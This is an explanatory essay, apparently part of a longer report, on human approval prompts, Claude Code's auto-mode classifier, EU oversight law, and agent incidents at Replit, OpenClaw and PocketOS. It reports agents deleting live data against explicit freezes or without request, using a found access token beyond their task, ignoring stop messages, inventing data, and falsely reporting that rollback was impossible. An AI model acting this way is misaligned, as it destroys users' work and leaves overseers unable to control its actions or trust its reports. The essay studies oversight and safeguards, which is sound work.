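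On 7 August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on most paid plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. In an update on 22 October, the company said auto mode would become the default in most other Claude apps the following week. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan. Users can still switch to manual approval.

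### What a 97% approval rate means

In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of prompts, and by August the company's figure was 97%. The mix of users seeing prompts may have changed, since those who had switched to auto mode no longer saw most of them, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that users became less careful.

Anthropic blames approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as the requests pile up. The approval rate alone can't establish this, because if 97 commands in 100 are harmless, someone who reads every command carefully will also approve 97. Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe commands. As further evidence of fatigue, it notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, compared with 3% of individual actions.

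However, people may reject a plan simply to improve a decent one. Anthropic's product documentation, *Permission modes*, describes the "no" option for a plan as a way to keep planning and tell Claude what to change. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, most people who could edit plans did so, yet they trusted flawed plans about as much as sound ones. The 39% therefore shows that users engage with plans, but not how many dangerous plans they catch.

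Users' choice of settings is clearer evidence that they found the prompts a burden. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or chosen not to be asked again about shell commands, which are text instructions to the operating system. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed.

Programmers also describe the fatigue themselves. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that prompts defeated the purpose of working faster "because every 10 seconds I have to click something."

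In the survey, 76.6% said they looked more closely when an agent wanted to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If users in general do this, approving 97% of prompts might be harmless, because they would save their attention for the few that matter. But respondents were describing their own habits, and they may overstate how carefully they read risky prompts.

Reading a prompt may not be enough either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt had been uninformative (a few reports involved both). Prompts usually show the command rather than what it will do to the files, so a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains. A user could read such a prompt carefully and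 still not know whether she could undo the result.

### One dangerous command

To compare people with auto mode directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

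The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
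| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the tester and auto mode to approve would have stopped 943 commands, six more than auto mode alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed. This made them a poor backup for auto mode, perhaps because the commands it missed also looked less alarming to the testers.

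The testers' performance also fell as the prompts accumulated. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. This is what approval fatigue would predict. (If testers who clicked quickly also reached more prompts, some of the decline could reflect who they were rather than how tired they had become.)

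But about five in six testers approved a dangerous command early in the session, before they had seen many prompts, so fatigue can't explain those approvals. The testers may not have understood the command, or they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. Showing people fewer prompts would help with fatigue, but not with misunderstood commands or assumptions of safety.

### Why people stop looking

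Pilots and factory operators had the same trouble with automatic systems long before AI agents. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on two related failures. Automation complacency is failing to monitor an automatic system closely enough, which happens when other tasks compete for people's attention. Automation bias is relying on an imperfect decision aid so much that people act on its wrong advice or miss problems it doesn't point out.

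Someone using a coding agent is in this position. She is thinking about her program when a prompt interrupts her with a question about something else. The agent's earlier requests were all fine, so the next one looks fine too. People also get worse at spotting a rare event the longer they watch for it, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. The fall from 17% to 5% fits this pattern, although the testers were busy with a task instead of just watching.

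Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice doesn't cure it. Training and instructions don't prevent automation bias either. This suggests that telling programmers to read each prompt properly is unlikely to work.

Some of the inattention may also be sensible. Suppose, for illustration, that one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, that a careful reader always catches the danger, and that reading a prompt takes ten seconds. If the reader's time is worth $60 an hour, reading costs about 17 cents per prompt. If an unnoticed mistake costs $20 to repair, reading saves an average of 2 cents per prompt, so clicking through is the better policy. If the mistake is irreversible and costs $5,000, reading saves an average of $5 per prompt. Someone who wrongly believes that she can undo the result will click through in both cases, and she will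 think this sensible until an irreversible mistake occurs.

### When a person approves in plain language

A separate experiment found people much better at refusing. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 US residents who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions went beyond the assigned tasks, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

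The 34 people who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreach. That is over four times the rate in Anthropic's experiment, but the tests were very different. Yan's participants had nothing else to do and saw 18 plain-language prompts, more than a third of which were for unauthorised actions. Anthropic's testers reviewed commands while doing other work, and only one command was dangerous. Yan's result shows that people can refuse many overreaching actions in favourable conditions, though they still let two in five through.

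In another group, a model reviewed the actions and passed ten to the person, including all seven that overreached. The 44 people in this group still approved 46% of the overreaching actions, so the effectiveness of an automatic check that refers hard cases to the user depends on the user's decisions.

A third group set a rule in advance for each of four kinds of action: spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could choose to allow it, forbid it or be asked each time. In 114 of their 140 rules, they chose to be asked, and they then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of all overreach. Yan added more people to this group after random assignment had ended, and only its difference from the people who approved every action remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. All three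 groups reported feeling highly in control, regardless of how much they blocked.

Permanence didn't make people especially careful either. Of the 34 people who approved every action individually, 12 let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, 12 let it buy travel insurance for $12, and only 7 let it post publicly that the user was travelling. An old timesheet has little value, so even people who care about reversibility might have let the assistant delete it. Still, participants seem to have cared more about who would see an action than about whether it could be undone. The students who wanted to check the email to the professor may also have been thinking about who would see it.

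Companies have begun to let people do more than approve or refuse an action. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's Bedrock Agents can return an action to a person, who can change its details before it runs. As with the adjustable forecasts, people may also change details that were already right.

### What auto mode checks, and what it lets pass

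Auto mode sorts actions roughly by how much damage they could do. Reading and searching files generally passes without review, because it changes nothing. Anthropic also lets edits to files inside the user's project pass, because people can review them through version control. Most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, go to the classifier unless the user's rules settle them.

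So some edits go unchecked because of a belief that they can be undone. For code, that belief is often correct, but undoing an edit requires a saved earlier version, which may not exist, and someone has to notice the mistake. Version control can show a programmer every line that an agent changed, but a programmer who clicked through the prompts may not read the list of changes either.

Anthropic later made exceptions. Edits to certain protected files go to the classifier even when the files are inside the project, and the first attempt to read a file outside the project triggers an approval prompt. The second exception addresses access to sensitive data, a concern largely separate from whether actions can be undone. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 98.1% of respondents were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, but 61.7% would never let an agent see sensitive data.

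For the actions it does review, the classifier works in two stages. A fast first pass decides only whether to block, and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model reasons through the case before deciding. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's attempted actions, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive justification can't affect its decision.

The automatic check has to assess what an action would really do and whether the user authorised it. By default, it blocks actions such as permanently destroying files that existed before the session, deleting cloud storage in bulk and sending private data externally. What the user says can lift many of these blocks. But a request to "clean up my branches" (parallel versions of a project) doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

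Anthropic's current documentation sets a strict standard for permission. A user who wants the agent to overwrite a project's shared history must name the branch, because general permission to "force-push" is not enough, and her approval normally covers one action. Prohibitions are easier to give. If she writes "don't push", the classifier blocks any push until she lifts the ban. But the ban can be lost if the software shortens a long conversation and drops the message that contained it, so Anthropic recommends a formal rule to anyone who needs a guarantee.

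Claude Code sometimes checks whether an action is reversible. Before running a command that would discard unsaved changes to a project, it checks whether there are any and passes the result to the classifier. This small check is useful because the same command can be harmless in one folder and destroy a day's work in another.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets approval prompts again.

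### When the classifier mistakes consent

In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases where Claude had overreached while working for the company's employees. The classifier missed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The test also left out overreach that nobody noticed, because each case came from an employee refusing the action or someone flagging it later.

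Anthropic's two-stage check gives up some safety for convenience. The fast first stage alone missed 6.6% of the overreaching actions, but it would have blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary ones. Adding the second stage cut needless blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. A user who cared only about irreversible losses might well prefer the first stage alone.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as permission for the action. For example, it could treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history, when the user had asked only for tidying. Anthropic says it tried to fix this by rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

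The students' instruction to OpenClaw to send an email was similarly ambiguous. A classifier can often detect from a command whether its effects are permanent, but, like a human assistant, it can only infer how much a person meant by a short sentence.

The break-even formula gives a sense of what these rates are worth. In the earlier example, each task brought a benefit of $10, but unrepaired errors cost an average of $100, a net loss of $90. Suppose that each check stopped errors at the rate it stopped actions in these tests:

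| Check before the action | Errors stopped | Net value per task |
|---|---|---|
| Testers in the August experiment | 13.6% | −$76.40 |
| Auto mode on real overreach, March | 83% | −$7.00 |
| Auto mode in the August experiment | 89% | −$1.00 |
| Break-even | 90% | $0 |

Auto mode would remove most of the loss, but someone who delegates only because it is on would still lose a little. This calculation assumes that the same errors occur in use as in the tests. It also leaves out mistakes that break no rule, such as a wrong figure in a permitted edit, which auto mode isn't meant to catch.

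### How much the comparison proves

Anthropic concluded that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested. But the company was testing its own product against a comparison it chose, and it benefits when customers let agents run for longer. The testers also had no project of their own to lose and nothing to gain from being careful. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Anthropic's experiment put people in such an environment, so 13.6% probably understates how often they would protect their own work.

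This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, however. To match auto mode on commands like these, people would have to refuse more than six times as many when their own projects were at stake. Yan's participants blocked about 60% in much easier conditions. Auto mode is very likely better than the approvals most users actually give, but it may not be better than a person who reads the prompts carefully. In March, Anthropic conceded that for such a person auto mode was "arguably a regression".

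The dangerous commands in the August experiment were also meant to be clearly dangerous, which suits a classifier that recognises danger well but misjudges consent. The actions from real sessions were harder to classify. Anthropic has improved the classifier since then but hasn't published a newer miss rate for those actions.

The company's evidence from ordinary use is weaker. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Serious meant at least 7 on a scale that combines severity with reversibility, from 0 for fully reversible local changes to 10 for irreversible company-wide harm. Deleting rows from a live database is an example of a 7.

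These are percentages of flagged sessions, so they can mislead if the systems flagged sessions in one mode more readily. For example, if each mode had 100,000 sessions, with 1,000 flagged in manual mode and 3,000 in auto mode, then 6.3% would be 63 harmful manual sessions and 2.4% would be 72 harmful auto mode sessions. Auto mode would have had more harmful sessions despite its lower percentage. Users also chose their own mode. People working on live databases may have kept manual approval because their work was riskier, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. Comparing all sessions from the same users before and after the default changed in August would be much more informative.

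Anthropic and Yan both acknowledge that outside researchers have found dangerous or unauthorised actions that automatic permission checks failed to stop. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode was better than constant prompts, but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resisting malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads.

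Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Making auto mode the default makes that advice harder to follow, because users now have to recognise a high-stakes change before it happens, without a prompt to alert them. People also stop watching after a long run of uneventful sessions.

### What European law asks of a human overseer

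Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to interrupt the system, for instance with a stop button, and to disregard, override or reverse its output.

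The article requires effective oversight, not a prompt before every action, and a person who approves 97% of requests by reflex would have trouble meeting that standard. It also names automation bias and says that overseers should be able to remain aware of it. If Parasuraman and Manzey are right that training and instructions don't prevent this bias, awareness alone will do little to prevent it.

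The article gives people the power to reverse an AI system's output, but it doesn't require that anyone be able to undo the consequences. If a system rejects a job candidate, a recruiter can overturn the decision. This works well if she does it the same afternoon, but a month later someone else may have the job.

Article 14 wouldn't normally cover a coding agent, because the high-risk uses include recruitment and credit scoring but not ordinary programming. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reported that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed uses, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules.

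## Replit's deleted database and other instructions that agents did not keep

In auto mode, a second model can enforce a user's "don't push" by blocking the command. Without such a check, a limit that a user types into the conversation works only if the agent's own model follows it. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, and Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, each gave an agent a limit like this and then posted that the agent had broken it.

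### Nine days with Replit

Replit's customers build applications by describing them to an agent, which writes and runs the code and manages the app's database. People call this "vibe coding". Lemkin, who is not a developer, founded SaaStr, which runs an online community and events for software entrepreneurs. In July 2025 he started building an app for that community with Replit and posted about his progress on X.

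His first prototype took a few hours. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), by 17 July he was calling Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. In three and a half days he had spent $607.70 on top of his $25 monthly plan. He then complained that the agent was covering up bugs with invented data and false reports, including one about a test of the app's code.

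On 18 July he posted that the agent had deleted the app's production database, which held its live data. He had declared a "code and action freeze", which barred the agent from changing anything without his explicit permission. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the chat in which he asked about the deletion. The agent replied that it had "panicked" and run database commands without permission, and that the lost records covered 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. When Lemkin asked it to score the severity of its actions, it gave 95 out of 100.

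The agent also told him that rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. On 19 July he posted that the agent was wrong and rollback had worked. Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data manually, which may just mean that he started the rollback himself.

On 20 July, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on X that the agent had deleted production data, which he called unacceptable. NDTV reported that he promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem.

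### Which details rest on one person's word

Masad's posts confirm the deletion but cover only part of Lemkin's account. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* and The Stack, a technology news site, quote more of what Lemkin wrote.

| Detail | Evidence from Lemkin | What Masad said |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted live data | Posts and screenshots | Confirmed it |
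| A freeze was in force | Posts and screenshots | Acknowledged complaints about code freezes in general |
| About 2,400 records were lost | The agent's own count | Gave no figure |
| The agent wrongly ruled out rollback | Posts | The agent lacked the proper internal documents |
| Rollback restored the data | Post of 19 July | Replit had backups and a one-click restore |
| The agent tried to hide the deletion | His own description | Did not confirm it |

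The Stack points out that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so outsiders can't check how he worded the freeze or whether something he wrote later seemed to lift it. The Stack also doubts that "production" is the right word for a project built so quickly, though the records of real executives and companies would have mattered to SaaStr either way.

News reports relied heavily on the agent's confession, which is weaker evidence than it seems. The agent wrote that it had destroyed months of work, but Lemkin had been building the app for little more than a week (the records may have taken longer to compile). It also wrote that it had destroyed all versions of the database, but Lemkin restored it by the next day. Its explanation that it had "panicked" is little evidence of why it ran the commands. Torsten Volk, an analyst quoted by TechTarget, says that a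 language model predicts what "sounds right", and a contrite story probably sounds right as an answer to an angry customer.

The cover-up is also less certain than the headlines suggested. In The Register's account, Lemkin complained about invented data before he discovered the deletion, so that data may have hidden earlier bugs rather than the deletion. The agent confirmed the deletion when he asked about it directly. Its false claim about rollback misled him, but an agent without the right documents could make that claim without trying to hide anything.

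The best-known detail is that Lemkin warned the agent eleven times in capital letters, but it is uncertain what the warnings were about. According to SaaStr's own account, they were about the code freeze. In The Register's report, the remark follows a description of a different failure, in which the agent filled a database with 4,000 fictional people.

### Why the freeze did not stop the deletion

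When an agent acts, the model reads the conversation and produces a tool call, such as a command to delete a table, and the surrounding software then runs that call with whatever access the agent has. Lemkin's freeze was part of that conversation, so it may have made a deletion less likely, but it did not restrict the agent's access. Once the model produced a destructive command, nothing in the software stopped it.

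That access was also wider than Lemkin had realised. SaaStr says that Replit's apps then used a single database for both development and live data, and accepts some of the blame for not considering this. A developer would normally experiment on a separate copy, where deleting everything would be only a nuisance. Lemkin thought his instruction protected the live data, but the agent already had the access it needed to delete it.

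Two days later, on 20 July, Lemkin reported another, smaller violation. He wrote that nobody could enforce a code freeze in apps like Replit, and that the agent had broken a new freeze seconds after he posted this. The Register reports that he then found Replit could not guarantee that it would run a test without deleting a database.

A model that follows instructions better would still be useful, because permissions are too coarse to express everything people want. Lemkin wanted the agent to stop changing code but keep answering questions and running tests, and a test may need to write some data. The shop owner from earlier sections can block her agent from sending email, but "be polite to Mr Ortiz, he's had a bad week" has to be an instruction. It seems sensible to use permissions for the few actions that could cause a large loss and instructions for the rest.

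### Asking the agent whether its mistake could be undone

Lemkin's second mistake was to believe the agent when it said that rollback could not restore the database. The Stack quotes Replit's documentation as saying that rollback covered "any database changes" as well as code, and blames Lemkin for not reading it. That seems a little harsh, because Replit was selling to people without technical training, and the agent, which was the part of the product he talked to, answered with complete confidence. Lemkin later told Fortune that if he had known then what he had since learned, he would have challenged the claim and found out that it was wrong.

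A false report that recovery is impossible makes recovery less likely, even when the recovery system works perfectly. In the break-even formula, *r*, the chance that recovery works, includes the chance that someone tries it. In the earlier example, where an unrepaired error costs $5,000, delegating gains $4.62 per task if people notice every error and rollback works 95% of the time. If one user in ten gives up because the agent has called recovery impossible, *r* falls from 0.95 to 0.855 and delegating loses $4.84 per task. A user may also believe the agent and start rebuilding by hand, and a later rollback would erase that work.

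The opposite error could be worse. If an agent wrongly tells a user that she can undo a deletion, she may approve it and discover the mistake only after the data is gone.

Users can check whether an agent has destroyed their records without asking the agent. Replit (2025) announced previews of earlier versions in its May 2025 release notes. According to Neon, which supplied Replit's databases, the software creates a branch of the database as it stood at the chosen checkpoint, connects a temporary version of the app to it and loads the code from the same moment. The user can look for the old records there without touching the live database, and if they are there, the agent is wrong about having destroyed them.

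### What Replit changed

Masad announced the main changes within days, and the most important was to separate development data from live data. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that new apps start with a clean production database, while the agent's changes go to the development database. Replit states in its current documentation that the agent cannot modify the production database at all, so the same destructive command would not reach the live records today. The agent can usually still read live data, but only through a read-only copy.

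An agent's mistake can still reach live data. Suppose the agent deletes the column of customers' phone numbers from the development database. When the user publishes the app, Replit applies the same structural change to production, where the real phone numbers are. Replit flags changes that could remove data, offers a test on a migrated copy and waits for the user's approval. If a table has been renamed and the user doesn't confirm that the change is a rename, Replit drops the data. The final protection is therefore an approval prompt, and the previous section showed how often people accept those without much thought. This prompt has advantages over the ones in Claude Code because it appears only at publication and warns about a specific loss.

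The restriction also concerns the production database that Replit manages. An app that uses another provider's database may not have the same protection.

The second change was Plan Mode, which lets users discuss and outline work without starting any changes to the code, according to the opening of Replit's announcement as reproduced by the aggregator PulseAugur. Such a mode is reliable only if the software withholds the editing tools while it is on. If the software only told the agent not to edit, the mode would be no more reliable than a code freeze typed into a conversation. SaaStr welcomed the idea but doubted that it would enforce a true code freeze. Plan Mode lets a user talk safely while the agent changes nothing, but Lemkin wanted some work to continue.

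Replit also improved its restore functions and gave the agent access to their documentation, which should make another false report about rollback less likely. But the scope of a rollback is easy to misread. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, one click returns a project to an earlier state but by default leaves the database unchanged. Restoring live data takes a separate procedure.

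### The customer stayed

Lemkin resumed work with Replit on 19 July, the day he announced the recovery, although Tom's Hardware reported that he would not trust it with any further projects. By the end of his experiment, he had concluded that Replit wasn't ready for non-technical people who wanted to build commercial software. When Masad announced the changes, Lemkin replied, "Mega improvements - love it!"

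In a later article on SaaStr, Lemkin wrote that he had released more than ten production apps since the summer of 2025, using Replit and Claude Code in particular, and that people had used the apps nearly a million times. He stopped building for about 90 days because he was exhausted. He also wrote that the tools had become much better.

Lemkin's enthusiasm isn't entirely independent evidence, because Masad had promised him a refund and, according to another SaaStr page, Lemkin gave a presentation at Replit about his first 125 days of building apps. But he kept using Replit, which shows that a company can keep a customer even after its agent breaks an explicit instruction, deletes live data and misinforms him about it.

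His reasons for staying are harder to establish. He got his data back within about a day, Replit changed the product, and he had found nothing else that let him build software so quickly. Any of these might have been enough to keep him. If rollback had failed, he might have left, which would have been evidence that recovery matters.

His comments to Fortune suggest that his trust became more selective. He kept relying on agents to build things, but said he would no longer take their word for what they had done. Lee and See call this functional specificity, and it seems well founded here, because the agent had built a working prototype but given a false account of the damage it had caused.

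### An instruction that disappeared

Yue's case involved OpenClaw, the agent that the students used to email a professor. As described earlier, it went through her Gmail inbox while she tried to stop it. According to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduced, she had asked the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, and told it, "don't action until I tell you to."

According to Yue, her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost her instruction. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* explains that compaction compresses a session that has grown too long for the model. The same process can drop a user's ban in Claude Code. The compressed summary evidently kept the job of clearing the inbox but left out its condition. This is Yue's own diagnosis, but the agent's messages fit it. One describes a command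 to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a "keep list", which suggests that the agent still had the task and some of its details.

Lemkin's agent seems to have failed for a different reason. When he questioned it, it referred to his directive to make no more changes without permission, so the instruction was probably still available to the model. Better instruction-following might have prevented the deletion at Replit, but it would not have helped Yue, whose instruction the software had removed from the model's input.

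Tighter permissions would have prevented both failures. Yue wanted suggestions, and an agent could have provided them with permission to read her mail but not to move or delete it. Those limits would have applied even if compaction dropped an instruction from the conversation.

Her attempts to stop the agent had a similar weakness. In the screenshot that Willison describes, she asked at 6:00 pm what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", while it went on issuing commands. Tom's Hardware reports that readers told her OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop". If they were right, that word alone might have worked where her longer messages didn't. A built-in command is more dependable than a request to the model, but it doesn't help much if the user doesn't know the exact wording.

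### Whether Yue's emails were gone

The more than 200 lost emails may have been recoverable, although Wang and colleagues recorded their loss as permanent. The agent's notes in the screenshot refer to moving messages to the trash, and Gmail keeps trashed messages for 30 days unless the user empties the trash sooner, according to Google's *Gmail messages are missing*. If the commands did what the notes described and nothing emptied the trash, Yue could have restored the messages the same evening.

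The messages were probably recoverable, but the posts that Willison reproduced don't mention whether she recovered them. The agent may have used some other command for part of the work.

Even if she got every message back, running to the computer was a reasonable decision. She could see from her phone that the agent was deleting mail and ignoring her, but she couldn't know what it would do next. Being able to undo deletions is much less reassuring while the agent is still working, because it might go on to empty the trash.

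### How each of them had come to trust the agent

The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that Yue tried the agent on a test inbox for weeks, and that it gained her trust on small tasks. She then gave it the same job on her real inbox. According to Tom's Hardware, she later blamed the episode on complacency and called it a rookie mistake.

Most people would recommend something close to her approach, which makes its failure more interesting than Lemkin's. A short clean record is weak evidence of reliability. An agent that fails in one run out of twenty has about a one-in-five chance of getting through 30 runs without a mistake. A longer trial might not have helped either, because the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, and the agent could have passed a thousand runs there and still dropped the instruction on its first full-sized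 inbox.

A useful trial has to include the conditions under which the agent might fail. Yue could have copied a few years of mail into the test account to see how the agent handled a long conversation. People who don't know about compaction wouldn't think to do this, but Yue worked on AI alignment and still didn't anticipate the problem. Parasuraman and Manzey found that experts become complacent too, and this seems to apply to people who study AI agents.

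Lemkin's trust was based on much less evidence, only a few days of rapid progress. Before he discovered the deletion, he had already seen the agent invent data and misreport a test. Unlike many participants in the 2015 forecasting studies, he kept using the agent after seeing it make errors. This difference may have more to do with the alternatives than with trust, since the participants could easily make their own forecasts, while Lemkin could hardly build the app without Replit.

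By 18 July he was publicly accusing the agent of lying to him, yet he believed its answer that his data could not be recovered. A person can distrust an agent in general and still rely on a particular answer, especially when it is bad news and he has no other source at hand.

### From two incidents to a rate

We can't estimate how often agents break explicit limits from these two cases, because people rarely post about an agent that followed an instruction to leave a database alone. Both users also had large audiences and unusually good stories, and a safety researcher losing control of her own inbox was bound to make the news.

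Suppose agents break 100 explicit limits in a month and journalists report two of the cases. The failure rate is one in 100,000 if users set ten million such limits that month, but one in 100 if they set 10,000. Newspaper readers would see the same two stories either way. If the user in the worked example cannot recover from an agent's errors, they need an error rate below one in 500, so delegating would be a good decision at the first rate and a bad one at the second.

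Lemkin's experience suggests a higher rate within his project, because he reported at least two broken freezes in about three days. But he didn't publish the full conversation, so nobody can count the instructions the agent followed.

A controlled test could show how often agents break stated limits, because it would also count the sessions in which they keep them. The 19.51% in *SNARE*, from the first section, covers all unauthorised actions, not just broken limits. The test would give an agent the same tasks with and without a sentence such as "change nothing until I approve it", and count how often the agent acted anyway. Some sessions would have to be long enough to trigger compaction, because an agent that keeps a limit in a short conversation may lose it in a long one. The results would also need to name both the model and the software around it, since Yue's instruction apparently disappeared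 in the software's handling of the conversation, and a test of the model alone would have missed that.

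## What rollback restores and what it cannot

Lemkin's agent wrongly told him that his database could not be recovered. Nine months later, the founder of another small company feared that his own data was unrecoverable, because an agent had apparently deleted the backups along with the database.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, the company was using the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in its staging environment, where developers test changes on a copy of the system. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane.

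The agent found that a login credential didn't match and tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. It needed an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, without realising that it also allowed deletions. The agent sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, which held the live database. Railway's software carried out the deletion in nine seconds, without asking anyone to confirm it.

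Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. But Railway's documentation indicated that deleting a volume also deleted its backups, and the newest copy he could use was three months old. He restored it. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at the rental firms to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest.

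On 27 April, Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reported that the restoration appeared complete.

Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives the company's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine, that the token gave access to the whole account, and that requests sent through Railway's API, its interface for other programs, deleted volumes immediately and permanently. Crane says Railway offered no token with narrower access, while Abdelwahab says it did but admits that the choice wasn't obvious. When critics said that PocketOS had given the agent too much access, Crane replied that the agent had found the access itself, according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*.

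Crane also says the agent broke explicit safety rules. His main evidence is a confession the agent wrote afterwards, but Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that such text doesn't show that an agent understands what it did. The rule the agent quoted was about destructive commands in Git, the version control system most programmers use, and didn't mention storage. But nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, so it overreached whether or not it broke a written rule.

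### Whether the backups were gone

Crane believed that the deletion had destroyed the backups, but Abdelwahab says it made them "look unavailable" in Railway's dashboard. The documentation supports Crane, since Railway was already warning customers in February that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. However, Abdelwahab says Railway also keeps "disaster backups" for every customer at another site. He doesn't say which copy Railway restored or how old it was, so the data came either from ordinary backups that had survived but didn't show in the dashboard, or from the off-site copy.

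Another Railway customer had lost a volume through the same API eleven days earlier. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee told the customer that such deletions were immediate and permanent. If Railway keeps disaster backups for everyone, it may have had a copy of that customer's data too. Whether a deletion is final can therefore depend on how hard the provider tries to reverse it. Crane had a widely read post and the chief executive's attention.

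Railway's dashboard already gave people 48 hours to cancel a deletion. Deletions through the API now have the same delay, according to Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), published on 1 May. So the agent's request could be cancelled today if someone noticed within two days. PocketOS lost its database on a Friday afternoon, and a company closed for the weekend might not have noticed until Monday, after the 48 hours had run out.

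### Five classes of reversibility

The PocketOS deletion met only the first of Waghmare and Sufi's three conditions for exact restoration, since Railway evidently had a full record of the earlier state. It failed the other two because PocketOS couldn't write that state back without Railway's help, and because by Saturday morning the deletion had already affected outsiders, namely the rental firms' customers at the counter.

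Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes, each with a suggested rule for how freely an agent may act. The examples in this table are illustrative.

| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing changes | Searching a folder | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | All three conditions hold | Renaming a private file | Act, then tell the user |
| R2, compensable | A further action at a known cost leads to an acceptable equivalent | Making a booking that can be cancelled for a fixed fee | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
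| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Deleting data that only the hosting company can restore | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Emailing one customer's confidential prices to another | Never act alone |

Waghmare and Sufi then labelled 536 tools that agents can use, such as tools for editing files or taking payments. Of the 203 that change anything, they labelled 115 (57%) irreversible. Anthropic found that only 0.8% of tool calls looked irreversible, but it counted every use of a tool, whereas Waghmare and Sufi counted each tool once, even if agents hardly ever use it. They also labelled each tool by the broadest effect it can have, which raises their share.

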